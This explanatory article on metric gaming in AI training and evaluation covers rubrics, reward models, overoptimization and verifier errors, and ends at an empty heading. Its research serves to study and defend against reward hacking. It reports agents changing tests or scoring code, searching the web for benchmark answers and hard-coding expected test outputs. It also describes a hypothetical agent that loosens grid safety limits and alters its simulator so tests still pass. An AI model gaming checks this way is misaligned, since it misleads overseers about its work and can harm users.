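# Metric gaming on open-ended tasks and the use of verifiable standards to anchor evaluation

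## What is an open-ended task, and what counts as gaming its metric?

Metric gaming means raising a score without a matching gain in the quality that the score stands for. In artificial intelligence, it is a particular problem on open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable results and no procedure that reliably decides whether a given result is good. Examples include giving medical advice, writing a report and planning research. Developers still need scores for this work to train and compare their models, so they use checklists, other AI models or the votes of human readers. These scores are proxies for a quality nobody can measure directly, and a model can learn to raise them while its work stays the same or gets worse. One proposed remedy is anchoring, which ties the score to something a reliable procedure can check, such as a proof, a test or a later outcome.

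Few tasks are entirely open-ended. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) call drawing software diagrams from a written description ill-defined, because one description allows several good diagrams and choosing among them takes interpretation. Yet a program can check whether the code behind a diagram is valid. Medical advice is similarly mixed. A pharmacist can look up whether the dose in an answer is right, but not whether the answer gave a frightened parent the right amount of detail. Only the dose has a ground truth, a correct answer that doesn't depend on who does the scoring.

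### Ways of scoring work

Developers grade mathematics problems with a program that compares the model's final number with the known answer. The program checks only the answer, so a lucky guess scores as well as a derivation.

Some work can be checked without a reference answer. A plumber tests a newly fitted bathroom by filling the pipes and looking for leaks. Programmers test code in a similar way, using a test suite that runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Very different programs can pass, but the suite covers only the cases that somebody thought to include. Exact answers and test suites are both verifiable standards, meaning that a reliable procedure can decide whether they have been met. Training that rewards a model for meeting such standards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

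A reliable check can still be a poor metric. Zhou and Shbita tested a dummy system on IFEval, a benchmark that uses fixed rules to check whether a model follows formatting instructions. The dummy answered every request with the same string of A's and scored 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model, because the rules did not check whether the text meant anything.

For an essay, a teacher uses a mark scheme: so many points for a clear thesis, so many for evidence. The counterpart in AI is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one particular request. Usually an AI judge, a language model that scores other models' output, decides whether a response meets each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the score as

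score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where c is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and w is the weight of that criterion. In their experiments a rubric had between 7 and 20 items, with a weight of 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. They also point out that an exact-answer check is just a rubric with a single item. What separates the mathematics problem from the essay, then, is less the form of the score than the verifier, whatever decides that an item is met. A program that compares two numbers is a far more dependable verifier than a language model deciding whether an explanation is clear.

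A judge at a village baking contest may be unable to say what a cake is worth out of a hundred and still know which of two is better. Pairwise preference relies on that ability. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people read two chatbots' answers to the same question and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. Developers use such choices in training too. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard method, a second model, the reward model, learns from many human choices to give each answer a number r, so that

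probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. The score predicts what people will choose, which may not be what benefits them.

Finally, some work can only be scored later. When an estate agent values a house, the sale price shows months later how good the valuation was. The same is true of forecasts and any other outcome-gradable problem, where the method is open but the result can be compared with ground truth. For AI products, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, treat users' ratings and later behavior, such as whether users keep coming back, as the gold standard, but add that these signals are often scarce or too slow to guide development. The signals are also weaker evidence of quality than a sale price is of a valuation's accuracy, since users may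 come back to a product that gave them pleasant but incorrect advice.

### How a score becomes behavior

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and drawing from those probabilities, so it can answer the same question in many ways. Reinforcement learning makes use of the variation. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write 16 answers to each question in a set of about 20,000 medical ones, and an AI judge scored every answer. The training algorithm then adjusted the model's internal numbers. Roughly, the push that each answer receives is

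push = (score of the answer − average score of the group) / spread of the group's scores

Answers that score above the average become more likely next time, and answers below it become less likely. If all 16 score the same, the model learns nothing from that question.

The update uses only the score, not the reasons for it. If the best-scoring answers opened with the most important advice, the model will tend to open that way in future. If they scored well because they were long and named more diseases, the model will tend to write longer answers that name more diseases. Either can happen without the model knowing that a score exists.

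In this loop the number is called a reward. When the same number is used to compare finished models, it is called a metric. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the two are the same kind of thing, since both estimate the quality of generated text, and both tend to give higher scores for features that merely accompany quality, such as length or a confident tone. The history supports this. In the 2010s researchers trained translation and summarization systems directly on their field's evaluation metrics, which counted the words that a text shared with a human-written reference. The systems learned to produce the right words in clumsy sentences. Metrics that compared meaning instead of words reduced the problem, and some of them were later used as rewards.

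Gehrmann also tested a three-year-old translation metric on a benchmark built for reward models. The metric scored 86 at picking the better of two English-to-Chinese translations, compared with 80 for the much larger GPT-4o, but it scored 59 to GPT-4o's 77 on Chinese-to-English. These results are weak evidence that old metrics are better, but they do show that metrics and reward models can be used for the same job. The two differ mainly in breadth, because a metric tends to measure one aspect of quality, while a reward model has to cover everything a company wants from its product, including when to refuse a request. Gehrmann advises against merging them. A developer who evaluates a model with the same score used to train it cannot independently check whether the training went wrong.

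### What counts as gaming

Wang and colleagues put the problem in symbols. For a request x and an answer y, let r*(x, y) be the answer's true worth and r̃(x, y) the score that the proxy gives it. The proxy gap is

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

In their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimization shifts a model towards answers that maximize r̃ while r* falls. Metric gaming is slightly broader because it also includes cases where true quality stays the same and cases where a person rather than a model games the metric. Nobody can observe r* on an open-ended task, so researchers have to infer the gap between r̃ and r*, usually by scoring the same answers with a second measure not used in training.

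The idea is older than language models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, note that later writers extended the remark to over-optimized metrics in general. Most people now know it as the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell made much the same point about social statistics in the 1970s. He argued that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more people corrupt it and the more it distorts what it was meant to monitor. One of his cases was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to the test. He thought such tests could be good indicators as long as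 teachers aimed at general competence.

An honest error is not gaming, even if the judge overlooks it and the score is too high. When a model gives the wrong dose because it never learned the right one, the scoring did not cause the mistake. It would be gaming if judges regularly passed confident wrong doses and marked down hesitant right ones, because training would then make confident wrong doses more common.

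Real improvement is not gaming either, even when the developer cares only about the score. If training against a thorough test suite makes a model write better code, both the metric and the quality have risen. Mixed cases are harder to classify and probably more typical. A longer answer may contain both more useful material and more padding, and a rise in its score can reflect both. A rough way to separate the two effects is to fix the suspected flaw in the scorer, rescore the same answers, and see how much of the gain remains.

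### Who does the gaming

Much metric gaming is unintentional. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and the resulting model is wordier or more flattering than before. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites formal work that explains, without assuming any bad intent, why training improves the qualities a metric measures and neglects the others.

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, can also attack the scorer directly during the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an account by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes agents that raised their scores on programming and AI research tasks by changing the tests or the scoring code, or by gaining access to an existing solution. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the company Scale AI caught models searching the internet for the answers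 to benchmark questions; blocking one site that hosts many benchmarks cut their performance by about 15%. Such behavior continues in newer models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents often write the expected answers to automated tests straight into their code, and that exploits now involve more steps. It also cites Thaman's finding that in 72% of reward hacking episodes the model wrote out an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, which makes intent an unreliable basis for defining metric gaming.

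Training seems to encourage this behavior during tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that, on the same tool-using tasks, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a closely related model trained with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. The paper calls this strong evidence of an association, but *EvalSafetyGap* calls it suggestive, which seems fairer for a single pair of models.

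Developers can also game a metric without changing any model's behavior. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few favored companies could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Scores on the site depend partly on luck, so the highest of many scores tends to be inflated. In a simulation with a family of models whose average score was 1200, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, which on the usual scale means winning about 57% of votes instead of half. A weaker family could overtake a stronger one this way. The chosen version may be somewhat better than the others, but its published score overstates the difference.

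*EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. Different kinds also need different remedies. Locking the test files stops an agent from editing them, but it doesn't prevent padded prose or stop a company from publishing one result out of twenty.

### One question, two perfect scores

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical advice, includes a rubric with 32 criteria for answering a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what the cause could be. The example here compares two hypothetical answers using four of those criteria, with their actual weights, and a fifth added for illustration, that the answer should send the user to be examined urgently.

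The first is about sixty words long. "Go to an emergency department now, and call an ambulance if you feel faint, short of breath, or weak or numb in an arm or leg. Whiplash is common after a car crash and may explain your neck pain, but neck and belly pain together can also mean a spinal injury or internal bleeding, and only an examination can tell."

The second runs to two thousand words and works through everything that might be relevant.

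| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the pain follows a car accident | 8 | Second sentence | Opening paragraph |
| Avoids a single certain diagnosis | 9 | Second sentence | A disclaimer after each of 26 possible causes |
| Lists concrete urgent warning signs | 10 | First sentence | Scattered through a list of 40 symptoms |
| Describes whiplash or neck strain as common after a collision | 7 | Second sentence | Third of the 26 causes |
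| Sends the user to be examined urgently | 10 | First five words | Second-to-last paragraph, after heat packs and posture |

Both answers score 44 out of 44. Wang and colleagues would place them in one equivalence class, a set of different behaviors that receive the same proxy score. But a person in pain, reading on a phone, might never reach the end of the long second answer. If that answer left out the urgent examination, it would still score 34 out of 44. On the full rubric, where the weights add up to 233, an answer that misses a criterion of weight 10 loses only about 4% of the points.

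A model can also earn points easily by naming relevant items. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision about how urgent a case is, and it takes almost no medical reasoning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Adding the name of a relevant item, with no analysis, raised the rubric score by an average of 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than rephrasing an answer changed it. A model trained against such rubrics replied to "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters. Physicians had written two criteria for that case, one of which required that any emergency referral be brief enough not to distract the user from seeking care. An AI judge found that the reply met neither.

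## Why does the lack of a ground-truth check make gaming easier?

The two answers to the car-accident question received the same score, although one was far more useful. Every scorer makes some mistakes like this. They matter more once a developer selects or trains for high scores, because the highest-scoring answers tend to be ones the scorer overrated. The resulting loss of quality depends on the size of the errors and, even more, on which answers they affect.

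### Quality plus error

Write the score of an answer as

S = Q + E

where Q is its true quality and E is the scoring error, positive when the scorer overrates the answer. (E is the proxy gap Δ with its sign reversed.) Suppose that the quality of a model's answers to some question follows a bell curve, the normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v, and that it is independent of quality, so that the scorer is as likely to overrate a bad answer as a good one. If an answer scores s, how good is it likely to be?

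Try the guess that its expected quality is a fixed share b of its score. The right share leaves a remainder, Q − bS, that has nothing to do with the score. Because E is independent of Q, the covariance of Q and S is simply the variance of Q, which is 1. The variance of S is 1 + v. So

Cov(Q − bS, S) = 1 − b(1 + v)

which is zero when b = 1/(1 + v). For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score. Writing E[…] for an average, this gives

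E[Q | S = s] = s / (1 + v)

Developers often use best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a question and they keep the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. If quality has a variance of 1 and the scorer's error has a variance of v, scores spread more widely than quality by a factor of √(1 + v). With v = 1, the winning score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. About 2.3 of that is quality, and the rest is scoring error that happened to favor the answer. With v = 0.01, which is closer to what a reliable check provides, the winning score averages about 3.26, of which 3.23 is quality.

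Error of this kind inflates scores, but selecting from more answers still improves quality. With v = 1, choosing from a million answers instead of 1,000 raises the winner's average score from 4.6 to 6.9 and its average quality from 2.3 to 3.4. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same formula for any two variances. They note that quality would always rise with the score if independent normal error were the only problem, but in their experiments quality eventually fell.

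### How selection can make answers worse

A hypothetical scorer measures quality exactly, except that a bug adds 10 points to one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality. Its scores correlate with quality at 0.95, compared with 0.71 for a scorer with normal error and v = 1. The table shows the average quality of the winner under each scorer.

| Scorer | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
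| No error | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Normal error, v = 1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Rare 10-point bug | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The bug usually doesn't occur among 100 answers, but among 1,000 it occurs at least once 63% of the time. The winner is then an answer of roughly average quality that happened to trigger it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. Errors are heavy-tailed if their extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. If such errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all answers as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score is much more likely to come from a large error than from very high quality. If errors are light-tailed, such as normally distributed ones,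 and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Developers often penalize a model during training for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance as a KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty does not reliably help when the scores are heavy-tailed, because a model can reach an enormous average score by very rarely producing a vastly overrated answer, which barely changes its probabilities. However, the two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed, both on random strings and on text from a chatbot, and a search for strings with extreme scores found no scores large enough to cause the problem.

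Errors don't have to be huge, though, if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but noisy about middling ones, those with quality between −1 and 1. Its error there has variance 4 and averages zero, so the scorer has no bias at any level of quality. Yet the best of 1,000 is almost always a middling answer that got lucky, with quality of about 0.4. Independent normal error of the same overall variance would have left about 1.7. (The paper gives the limit under ever harder selection as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, which is still far below what the best answers offer.)

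*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses best-of-N when quality has an upper limit. If the scorer's error is normal and independent of quality, the quality of the chosen answer climbs towards the limit as N grows. With Laplace error, which has somewhat fatter tails, quality levels off below the limit, and with heavy-tailed error it returns to that of a random pick. When the error is normal but largest for bad answers, the result can be worse than a random pick, because the highest scores then go to bad answers with large errors in their favour. In one such simulation, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

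That figure looks reassuring only because it averages over all answers. Best-of-64 picks an answer from the top 1% of scores about half the time, so a scoring fault confined to that 1% can decide the outcome without noticeably affecting the average. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, reach a similar conclusion about training. In their calculations, training with a scorer that ranks the best 10% of answers correctly and misgrades the rest soon gets close to the best achievable result. If the scorer misranks the best answers, results look acceptable under light optimization but collapse as optimization increases.

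Training can also make errors more common. In reinforcement learning, once a few answers have triggered the 10-point bug, the model is likely to produce more like them, whereas in best-of-N the bug still affects one answer in 1,000 however many answers the developer draws.

### What the overoptimization experiments measured

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the ground truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

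The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score typically rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how much the scorer's errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with N up to 1,000, where d is about 2.4, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early.

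Independent normal error cannot produce the fall, so the cause must be independent error with a different distribution, such as the rare bug, or some other failure of the proxy. Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mainly from optimized answers becoming unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy that learned from ordinary answers to favor longer ones may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and quality explains the fall, which is compatible with Gao and colleagues' explanation.

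*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices as the truth, and the reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so padding does not fully explain it.

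More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-N experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each one reached. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

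√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The measured peaks fitted this curve closely, though for the smallest proxies plain log M fitted about as well. The formula also suggests how far to optimize. A developer who lets K grow much faster than log M gains nothing more and risks the decline.

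In all these experiments, the researchers used another model's judgments as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out another problem, the difference between what raters choose and what people want.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimize?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a model can never lower the true reward by raising the proxy. They compare policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some policy above another that has a higher true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

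In one of their examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because no plan gets more points than another while being worth less to the owner. But if the robot can act at random, it could clean only the attic half the time and nothing the other half, which earns 0.5 proxy points on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns no points and is worth 1. The worse policy now gets the higher proxy score, so the proxy has become hackable.

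They prove that this happens almost everywhere, assuming finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The proof also assumes that the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that every small change to the probabilities of some policy gives another available policy. Then an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two treats every policy as equally good. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is informative without being equivalent to the true reward. Language models choose their words at random, so the robot that acts at random is the closer comparison.

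The theorem shows that a reversal is possible, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict because it also counts behavior that would be excellent but scores badly, and training is unlikely to reach such behavior. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) agrees that the condition is too restrictive, and argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from scores that never had much to do with the goal and specify how low true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking.

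The theorem applies to checkable tasks as well as open-ended ones. For example, a test suite that ignores speed is hackable if the developer cares about speed. But a checkable task can meet the condition exactly. If the whole job is to find a number and a program compares the result with the right number, the proxy and the true reward are the same.

### What is special about open-ended tasks

The most important difference is that nobody observes E. If a task has a check, a developer can run it on the answers that a reward model scored highest and see whether they are any good. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five sets of tasks with checkable results, a total of 65 combinations. In six of them, all on programming tasks, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than the average answer. One model did best when choosing between two programs, and its success rate was about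 6 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. Three others did worse than a random pick even with two programs, and by 32 they had lost between 8 and 17 points.

Such failures were rare, and labeled results made them fixable. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to decide how many candidates each reward model should choose from and tested these limits on the other half. In the six bad cases, this raised the success rate by about 9 points. The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without labels, was a poor guide to where a limit would help. On an open-ended task, a developer who has only the scores sees them keep rising and can't tell where quality peaked. Some checkable work has the same problem, because a developer who scores code with a reward model and never runs the tests doesn't observe E either.

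A large space of possible outputs is often given as another reason. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the argument precise for a highly capable agent that pursues a fixed score for outcomes. They prove that a safe score must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about what the designer wants. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and p is the highest probability, across all outcomes, that the agent could bring about a given one if it tried. If p is one in a million, the designer has to supply a million times D. A designer can patch any single failure after seeing it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

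The proof assumes that knowing the worth of one outcome gives no information about the worth of others, or only about others in the same group. Real scorers generalize to answers they haven't seen, so the bound is probably too pessimistic for something like a report or a letter. The argument also applies to work with checks. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Mathematical proofs are also endlessly varied, but a proof checker applies the same rules to all of them. A large space of possible answers does harm only where the scorer makes errors, because a larger space then contains more of those errors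 to find.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that an agent with limited effort will put too little of it into the qualities an evaluation doesn't cover. Any evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter, and its coverage shrinks as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that matters. If every pair does, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities to check and 20 tools give at least 210. A team that manages three checks per tool would cover at most 55% of the qualities with 10 tools and 29% with 20.

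The result compares the agent with an ideal one that uses the same effort perfectly. It doesn't imply that the neglected qualities get worse in training, and they may well improve if the model becomes more capable overall. The result applies to test suites as much as to rubrics, and is weakest where a single check covers everything the user wants.

A more distinctive difficulty with open-ended tasks is that faults are harder to list than merits. A rubric for medical advice can list what a good answer contains in perhaps 30 items, but an answer can go wrong in any number of ways, such as inventing a drug interaction, burying the urgent advice or frightening someone for no reason. Rubrics in use list far more merits than faults. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, whose instructions describe the task without listing every action that is permitted or forbidden.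 An unlisted fault lowers Q and leaves S unchanged, so E rises by the amount that quality falls. This is the dangerous kind of error from the earlier examples, where error depends on quality. Leaving faults unlisted also favors long answers, since each added sentence may satisfy another item while any harm it does goes unpenalized.

An exact-answer check accepts only the correct result, so nobody has to foresee the possible mistakes. A proof checker similarly rejects every invalid step without a list of fallacies. Test suites protect only partly against unforeseen mistakes, because a program can pass every test and still have a security hole that nobody thought to test for.

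Finally, the judge may share the model's blind spots. Suppose an AI judge's error has a variance of 1, half of it random and half common to all similar judges because they learned from similar text. Averaging many judges removes the random half, which raises the average quality of the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers from about 2.3 to about 2.6. But the winning score of about 4.0 still overstates the quality by 1.3, and adding more judges of the same kind will not reveal this because the averaged scores are so stable that they appear to contain no error.

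Experiments can have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the training rubrics and to choose the better answers in their main evaluation. They did this deliberately so that differences in taste between two judges wouldn't confuse the results, and it suits their question of how well a rubric captures one judge's preferences. But this setup can't reveal a mistake that GPT-4.1 makes in both roles. Human raters don't fully solve the problem, since the same confident errors can persuade them too.

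A program that checks an answer against a known number is not affected by the model's mistaken beliefs, provided the number is right. Tests are less independent when the same model writes both the code and the tests. If the model misreads the request as asking for prices before tax, it may write code that leaves out the tax and a test that expects the lower price, and the code will pass.

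## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric?

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, an AI judge marks a model's answers against a rubric, and the marks serve as the reward. Training with verifiable rewards had greatly improved models at mathematics and programming, but it only worked where a program could check the result, so developers took up rubric-based training in 2025. Both *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) and the work of Gunjal and colleagues start from this limit.

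Reward models, the older option for open-ended work, need many human comparisons, and their standards are implicit. A rubric can at least be read, so a developer can find a bad criterion and change it. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* traces the use of rubrics to safety training, where companies changed their rules faster than they could collect new human judgments, so they had AI models apply the written rules directly.

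### From marks to reward

The rubric formula given earlier is a weighted average of the criteria that an answer meets. Some rubrics also list faults, which carry negative weights. The reward then becomes

reward = (weight of merits present + weight of faults absent) / total weight

where a fault's weight counts without its minus sign.

One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for recommending 150 units, 3 for using the patient's data, 9 for various explanations and 1 for not recommending the full dose without mentioning the risk. An answer that applies the formula to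 the patient's data and recommends all 780 units with no warning earns 8 of the 23 points, while an answer that says only "about 150 units over four hours" earns 6. In training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these points with standard weights for essential, important and optional items and for faults, which puts the safe answer only slightly ahead, at 36% to 32%.

Even so, training on such rubrics worked better than asking a judge for a single mark out of ten. It improved a 7-billion-parameter model's score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. The second gain is reassuring because that test has an answer key. But much of the advantage on HealthBench may come from giving the judge more information. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, training with single marks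 gave a score of 23.9%, or 31.7% when the judge could see a reference answer. Rubrics written without reference answers gave 32.0%, and rubrics written with them gave 35.9%.

Huang and colleagues' model, Rubicon-Preview, had more mixed results in an outside comparison. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that Rubicon-Preview beat the model it was built from on several open-ended benchmarks but did worse on IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model follows instructions.

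### Checking the judge with stronger judges

A model's rubric score can rise because its answers improve or because the judge makes mistakes in the model's favor. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separated these causes by having stronger judges grade the same answers against the same rubrics.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also marked the answers, but they used its marks only for evaluation, not for training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical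 criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong verifier agreed on 92% of both. The strong verifier costs much more to run, which is partly why developers often use weak ones.

Those agreement figures make the weak verifier look better than it is. According to the panel, the untrained model meets about 29 of every 100 medical criteria. The weak verifier misses about 7 of these and wrongly credits about 10 others, so nearly a third of its roughly 32 credits are wrong before training begins.

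To see what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 25 steps and had it answer 300 test questions per subject. They call a criterion newly credited if the training verifier credits it now but did not in the previous copy. Then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the verifier newly credits 40 equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject 26 of them, the rate is 26/40, or 65%. A criterion that only two judges reject doesn't count, so Mahmoud and colleagues regard the rate as a lower bound.

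Under the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medical runs with the weak verifier, the rate for larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel rated their answers higher overall.

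The exploitation rate covers only the latest credits, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the improvement was false. In the weak medical run, the panel's own score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 before slipping to 0.36 by step 450. Late in training, when few real gains are left, the latest credits probably include many criteria that the verifier credits in one copy, rejects in the next and credits again later.

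A similar reversal occurred on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the physicians' rubrics. With the weak verifier, the trained model's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but its scores give about 19%. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

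The panel is also made of language models, so it may share the verifiers' blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's members and both verifiers with medical and science experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using a measure (macro-F1) that weights passes and fails equally. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, the strong verifier 80, and the weak verifier 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong verifier was about as close to the experts as the panel was, so the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the 15–28% of the strong verifier's new credits that it rejected. Panel mistakes are less likely to explain the rise under the weak verifier, because the panel stayed the same throughout and HealthBench scores began to fall at about the same time.

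### How verifiers get it wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs and had GPT-5.4 describe in one sentence why each mistake happened. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size.

In 36% of cases, the verifier credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, although its instructions were to give credit only if every part was present. For example, a criterion might require an answer to name a drug's side effect and explain why it occurs, and the verifier would give credit for the name alone. In another 35%, the verifier credited something the answer only implied, such as a recommendation to see a doctor inferred from a worried tone. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim.

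The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model produced more and more of the loosely relevant material that both verifiers tend to accept, and doesn't seem to have found a special trick. Splitting compound criteria into separate items should help with the first group of mistakes, but avoiding the others depends on how carefully the verifier reads.

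### A warning sign that needs no judge

Marking every criterion with three of the strongest models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that uses only the model in training. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each question. They then compute how probable those answers are, per token (a word or part of a word), with the rubric in view and without it. The self-internalization gap is

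gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

If the averages are −1.3 and −1.0, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative because showing the model the rubric makes these answers more likely. As the model learns to answer this way without the rubric, the gap moves toward zero.

In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training verifier's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with the two larger models, stopping at the gap's peak again left the panel's score almost as high as its own peak.

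The method relies on the model writing good answers when it can see the rubric, and the panel's scores indicate that it does. In the weak medical run, those answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83, while answers written without the rubric never scored above 0.38. But the gap measures only how closely the model follows the rubric. In the strong medical run, the gap kept improving to the end, even though the answers had become worse in ways the rubric hardly covered.

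### When the rubric itself is incomplete

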